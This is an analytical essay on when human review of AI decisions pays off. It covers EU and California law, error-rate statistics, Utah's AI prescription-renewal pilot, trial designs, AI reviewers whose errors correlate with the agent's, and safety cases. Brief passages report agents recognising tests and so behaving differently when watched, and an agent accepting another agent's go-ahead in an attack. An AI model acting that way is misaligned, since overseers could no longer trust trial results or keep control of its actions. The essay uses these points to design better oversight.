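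Holding someone accountable justifies oversight only if that person has real control. Otherwise the organisation has just decided in advance whom to blame. These replies therefore support appeals and the power to suspend a system more than having a person approve each decision.

### What the law requires

European and Californian law differ in how precisely they define a proper human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

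Guidelines from European data protection authorities are meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click a button. They say that the oversight must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so having a person at the end of the process is not always enough to avoid the rule. But the incentive that worries Green remains, because an organisation that adds a reviewer with real authority may no longer owe people the safeguards in Article 22, even if the reviewer rarely notices a mistake.

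Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and dismissing people. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much, since people often trust machines even after a warning not to. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

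These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not generally require human sign-off. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds less protection if both tend to trust the machine.

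California's "No Robo Bosses Act" comes closest to describing what a reviewer should do. From July 2027, reviewers will have to corroborate the software's output with other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. In the timecard case, a reviewer who did this would probably find the record of protected leave. The law addresses missing context better than automation bias, because a reviewer who starts from a recommendation to dismiss may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

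All three laws therefore set conditions beyond a person's presence, covering the reviewer's authority, training or evidence, but none requires her to catch a minimum number of errors. A reviewer who opened every file and always agreed with the software could satisfy all three, and her employer would not have to find out how often she was wrong.

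## What evidence would justify less human oversight

An employer that keeps a human reviewer only to satisfy the law may be paying her and still losing money to errors she misses. To decide whether to keep her, the employer has to compare the losses she prevents with the cost of her time and her own mistakes, using enough cases to make the comparison reliable.

### When review pays for itself

Let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *L* the average loss from an error. Reviewing one decision then prevents an average loss of *e*·*c*·*L*. The review costs *R* in staff time. Reviewers also wrongly overturn a share *w* of the system's correct decisions, at a cost of *W* each time. Review is therefore worth keeping when

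*e*·*c*·*L* > *R* + (1 − *e*)·*w*·*W*.

The table uses illustrative numbers. Reviewers catch half of the errors and overturn 1% of correct decisions. Each review costs $4, and each correct decision overturned costs $100.

| The system's error rate | Loss per error | What one review saves | What one review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $10 | about $5 |
| 0.2% | $2,000 | $2 | about $5 |
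| 0.2% | $1 million | $1,000 | about $5 |

If each error loses $2,000, review costs more than it saves once the system errs in fewer than about one decision in 200. If each error loses $1 million, the break-even point is about one in 100,000. The break-even point also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, and each error loses $2,000, review isn't worth its cost until the system errs in about 5% of decisions. A system with that error rate probably needs a better reviewer, or shouldn't be making the decisions.

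The average cost of an error can be misleading. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $190,100, so the average is still $2,000. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the $100 errors but never the expensive one saves about 50 cents per decision, not the $10 calculated from the average. An employer should therefore run the calculation separately for each kind of error and include losses to other people, since a wrongly dismissed employee may lose far more than the company does.

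The inequality leaves out some benefits of oversight, such as engineers taking more care when they expect questions. It also shows only whether review improves the system's decisions. The people who did the job before might still make better decisions than the system does alone, so the employer needs their error rate too.

### How many decisions count as proof

The employer has to estimate *e* from a trial. If the trial covers *n* independent cases and produces no errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains it to doctors.

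If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n*·ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

To show that a system errs in fewer than one decision in 200, an employer needs 600 decisions without an error. For one in 10,000 it needs 30,000, and for one in 100,000 it needs 300,000. A single error in *n* decisions raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the trial for one in 200 then needs about 950 decisions instead of 600.

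The rule of three assumes that observations are independent. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day makes 30,000 in a month, but its errors may all come from a data feed that breaks on some days. In that case the employer has only 30 independent observations, one for each day. Even if no errors appeared in that month, the rule of three implies that up to 10% of days could still be bad.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles. By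 June 2026, Waymo's driverless fleet had not quite reached 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show whether self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet operator can estimate its injury rate far sooner than its death rate. An employer using an AI system can likewise count small errors while it waits for evidence on ruinous ones, provided the two have similar causes.

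A shop manager may dismiss four people a year. After ten years without a wrongful dismissal, the upper bound on the error rate is still 7.5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 75 years without one. A chain with 400 branches could pool its 1,600 dismissals a year, but copies of one AI system may share a fault, and the chain would have to establish that each dismissal was right.

Rare decisions are cheap to review. At $500 each, four careful reviews a year would cost $2,000, which is little compared with the cost of one wrongful dismissal. The practical case for keeping human sign-off is therefore strongest for decisions that are rare and costly to get wrong, regardless of the system's ability.

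### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged autonomy, in which an AI system gains authority step by step as it meets stated reliability thresholds. In January 2026, Doctronic's AI system began handling prescription renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The system checks a pharmacy database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

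The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms that the state and the company signed in October 2025. Doctors review prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists several performance measures, including how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set a required score for any of them.

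Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the first threshold was 250 decisions in each drug class, although the signed agreement set it at 250 patients in total. The state later adopted a rule similar to the reported one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system now needs 250 filled prescriptions within a group of medications, and the office's approval, before it can send renewals in that group straight to the pharmacy.

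This rule is better than the old one, under which the system could have earned the authority to renew blood thinners mainly by handling allergy tablets. But even if all 250 cases in a group pass, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1.2%. Whether that is good enough depends on the drug. Suppose the costs in the table still apply, and a wrong renewal costs an average of $200 for an allergy tablet and $50,000 for a blood thinner. Prior review of allergy tablet renewals then costs more than it saves if the error rate is below about 5%, so 250 clean cases are plenty. For the blood thinner, the break-even rate is about 0.02%, and it would take 15,000 clean cases to show that the error rate is below that.

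The results so far are not clear-cut. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

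The 97% is hard to interpret because only the disputed cases went to a second doctor, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two doctors each approved a random 91% of renewals without reading them, at least one would approve about 99%. The 91% figure understates the system's accuracy to some extent, since a doctor who asks for more information hasn't found an error. But it may also be too high, because the doctors work for Doctronic and judged recommendations the system had already made, which invites automation bias. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

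A slide in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging for routine cases, but if doctors disagree with each other on several cases in every hundred, their agreement with the system can't show whether it makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand. To find out, the state would have to follow patients and count how many were harmed.

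The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, mentions no serious safety incidents but notes that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities. Even if none of 250 patients had a serious incident, the underlying rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%.

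The pilot also provides some evidence on whether the system knows when to ask for help. It passed 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of the clinical referrals overcautious. Out of 100 requests, that makes roughly 19 referrals that doctors thought justified. Among the 72 renewals it recommended, the first doctor wanted more information in about six or seven. By the first doctors' standard, then, the system asked for help in about three-quarters of the cases that needed it. Counting only the cases in which neither doctor was satisfied, the share rises to about nine in ten. (This treats all the referrals as clinical ones, which may not be exactly right.)

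Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless referrals but would probably also let through some cases that the current version refers. The cases already reviewed would then come from a version no longer in use, and the state would need some reviewed cases from the new one.

Missing context is a particular concern here because patients supply much of their own medical history. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the record kept by the patient's regular doctor. It compared the advantages of access with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, since, according to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew without speaking to the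 patient. To learn whether the AI or clinicians make more mistakes, the state could send the same requests to several ordinary clinics and have doctors judge all the decisions without knowing who made them.

The company's earlier evidence came from a different task. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But an urgent-care visit begins with a new complaint, whereas a renewal can go wrong because something, such as kidney function, has changed unnoticed since the last prescription.

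The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose doctors might have raised such points, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was still true in July, when ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

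The pilot's design has many strengths. The authority is narrow, pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor, patients can ask for a doctor, and the state can end the arrangement at any time. Its weakest point is how much it reduces review at each stage. Reviewing all of the next 1,000 patients' cases would lower the bound to about 0.3% if nothing went wrong. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases at that stage, and 100 cases without a problem would lower the bound only to 3%.

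A newer Utah pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams, has clearer thresholds. Under the state's FAQ, prior review can end only if the system agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time and never ignores a rule that should have stopped it. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall short. But the first stage covers 100 patients, according to the HealthDay article *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A system with a true agreement rate of only 90% would still have about a 6% chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100, which seems an acceptable risk for acne cream.

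### Choosing a trial

The Utah trial mostly tests whether doctors agree with the system's decisions. That addresses only part of the argument for keeping people in charge, and other trials test other parts.

| Trial | What the tester does | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Records and scores the system's decisions without carrying them out | Whether the system lacks the context or judgment for its usual cases | The system never has to live with its own decisions |
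| Randomised removal of review | Skips review in a random share of cases and compares the outcomes | Whether oversight makes up for what the system lacks | Some people bear the errors that review would have caught |
| Planted errors | Inserts known mistakes and counts how many reviewers catch | Whether reviewers notice errors | Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Unusual cases | Gives the system cases its designers didn't plan for | Whether it can handle cases outside the rules | Testers can include only what they think of |
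| Tests of asking for help | Removes a needed fact or authority and watches whether the system stops | Whether it recognises the limits of its context and authority | A system may ask more readily if it suspects a test |

A shadow trial is the natural place to start because it harms nobody. It suits separate decisions, such as prescription renewals, much better than a long job. In a shadow trial of an AI shop manager, a person's orders would still stock the shelves, so a bad order by the AI in March could not cause a shortage in April. The trial would therefore miss the kind of compounding error that ruined some runs of Vending-Bench. The selective labels problem would also remain, for instance in hiring.

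Removing human review from a random selection of cases gives the most direct answer, because it measures the combined effect of reviewers' good and bad corrections. The MASAI breast-screening trial did something close to this when it gave most mammograms one reader instead of two. Such a trial must be large when errors are rare. If review cuts the share of wrong outcomes from 1% to 0.5%, the trial needs about 4,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. If the rates are a tenth of those, it needs about 47,000. The employer should also limit the trial to decisions whose errors it can put right, such as refunds rather than dismissals.

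Testing reviewers with planted errors takes far fewer cases, and airport security already does it. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. The catch rate also helps estimate how often the system errs. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors and find 10 real ones in 2,000 decisions, there were probably about 20 real errors, or 1%. Without the planted errors, the employer might have assumed there were only 10. The tester has to plant errors sparingly, because people notice problems more easily when they are common.

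Tests with unusual cases bear most directly on judgment, but their results mean little without knowing how common such cases are. Suppose a system gets 99.9% of ordinary cases right and 70% of unusual ones. If 1% of cases are unusual, its overall error rate is about 0.4%, which is low enough to drop review in the $2,000 example. If 5% are unusual, the same system has an error rate of about 1.6%, and review is worth its cost again. The share of unusual cases could rise that much within a week when a shop moves to a new city or a hospital faces an epidemic. An employer should therefore keep sampling decisions after it stops reviewing them all, and track how often the system gets cases unlike those in the trial.

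A test of whether an agent asks for help should count both how often it asks when it should and how often it asks when it needn't, because an agent that asked about everything would never miss a case that needed a person. The cases should include missing facts and conflicts over authority, such as a customer who claims to speak for the owner or a request from another agent. The test should also continue after the agent pauses, to check whose approval it accepts. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused but then accepted another agent's go-ahead, and a test that ended at the pause would have passed it.

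All of these results apply only to the version of the system that produced them, with the instructions and tools it had. After a model update, an employer that knows nothing about the changes should return to an earlier stage of review. The employer can save some work by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. If they agree on 29,900 out of 30,000, people need to examine only the other 100 to see whether the new version is better or worse on those cases. This works only if the old version's decisions were sound, and it doesn't help much with agents, whose decisions over months depend on one another.

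Relying on a trial also means assuming that the system will behave the same way afterwards. Some agents have recognised simulations as tests, and a clean record is weaker evidence if the agent can tell when people are checking. If an employer doesn't let the agent know which decisions will be reviewed, the agent at least has no simple way to behave well only on those.

### AI systems as reviewers

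If people are slow and inattentive reviewers, an AI system might do the job better. Anthropic has already replaced most human approvals in Claude Code with an automatic check, and under Utah's agreement a language model judges every conversation between Doctronic's system and a patient. Software may review a decision for a few cents, so its reviews could be worth the money even when errors are too rare to justify paying a person to look for them.

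Wrong overrides then become the main cost. In the $2,000 example, suppose the reviewer costs 5 cents, catches half of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions. Including the cost of those wrong overrides, each review costs about $1.05, and the break-even error rate falls from about 0.5% to about 0.1%. With a tenth as many wrong overrides, it falls to about 0.015%.

The larger problem is that two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make the same mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from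 different developers.

An AI reviewer catches fewer mistakes when its errors correlate with those of the agent it checks. Suppose each gets 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the reviewer raises an alarm whenever their answers differ. If their errors are independent, both choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3% of questions, and those errors pass unnoticed. If the reviewer instead errs on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and 60% of those errors match the agent's, the figure rises to 3%, which is nine times as high.

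*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached a similar result using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Using a reviewer model from another company may therefore help less as models improve, although it is still probably better than having a model review a copy of itself, as happened with Claudius and its AI chief executive.

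Both measurements used models that developers have since replaced, and most of the questions had a fixed set of answers, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for managerial decisions.

Correlated errors don't rule out AI reviewers, because human reviewers set a fairly low standard. An AI reviewer that shared most of the agent's blind spots and caught 40% of dangerous commands would still catch about three times as many as Anthropic's testers did. The employer has to measure the catch rate for the pair of models it plans to use, with errors that the agent really made. A tester may invent errors that neither model would make, and the reviewer may find those easy to catch.

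AI and human reviewers can also work in sequence. Say an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and an AI reviewer flags 200 actions, including 12 of the dangerous ones. A person who reads only the flagged actions has a fiftieth of the work, and 6% of what she sees is dangerous rather than 0.2%, so she is more likely to stay alert. But she has no chance of catching the other eight unless she also checks a random sample of the unflagged actions.

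For some purposes, an AI reviewer can't replace a person. It can't yet accept legal responsibility for a dismissal, and it has the same difficulty as the system it reviews in learning facts that nobody wrote down. If that system has bad aims, a reviewer with similar training might share them. A manager who replaced human sign-off with AI review would still need a person with the authority to suspend both systems.

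### Safety cases

An error rate from one trial covers only part of what an employer has to establish. A safety case brings the parts together in a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapt the method to AI. A developer could argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

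A shop that wanted to let an agent approve refunds under $50 without review could write a small safety case. It would have to support four claims:

- The agent wrongly approves or refuses fewer than one refund in 200, as shown by at least 600 clean decisions in a shadow trial.
- Customers can't get around the limit by splitting a large refund into small ones or by inventing a manager's approval, as shown by people paid to try.
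- Staff can find and correct a wrong refund within a week.
- Full review resumes after a model update, or if monthly samples suggest an error rate above one in 200.

Setting the argument out this way lets a critic attack a particular step. She might accept the shadow trial but point out that it took place in January, when customers return far more gifts than usual. Listing the claims separately also shows how small doubts add up. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and its doubts about them are unrelated, it should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

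A safety case can't reveal a danger that nobody thought of. It also tempts people to collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because of that assumption, the people who prepared the safety case didn't look closely.

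The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe rather than argue that it is safe. For an AI agent, an employer could give that task to people outside the team that built it and pay them for each failure they find. If they make a serious attempt and find nothing, that is better evidence than a document written by people who wanted to conclude that the agent was safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried and how well they know the work, so an experienced shop assistant may be more useful on the team than another engineer.
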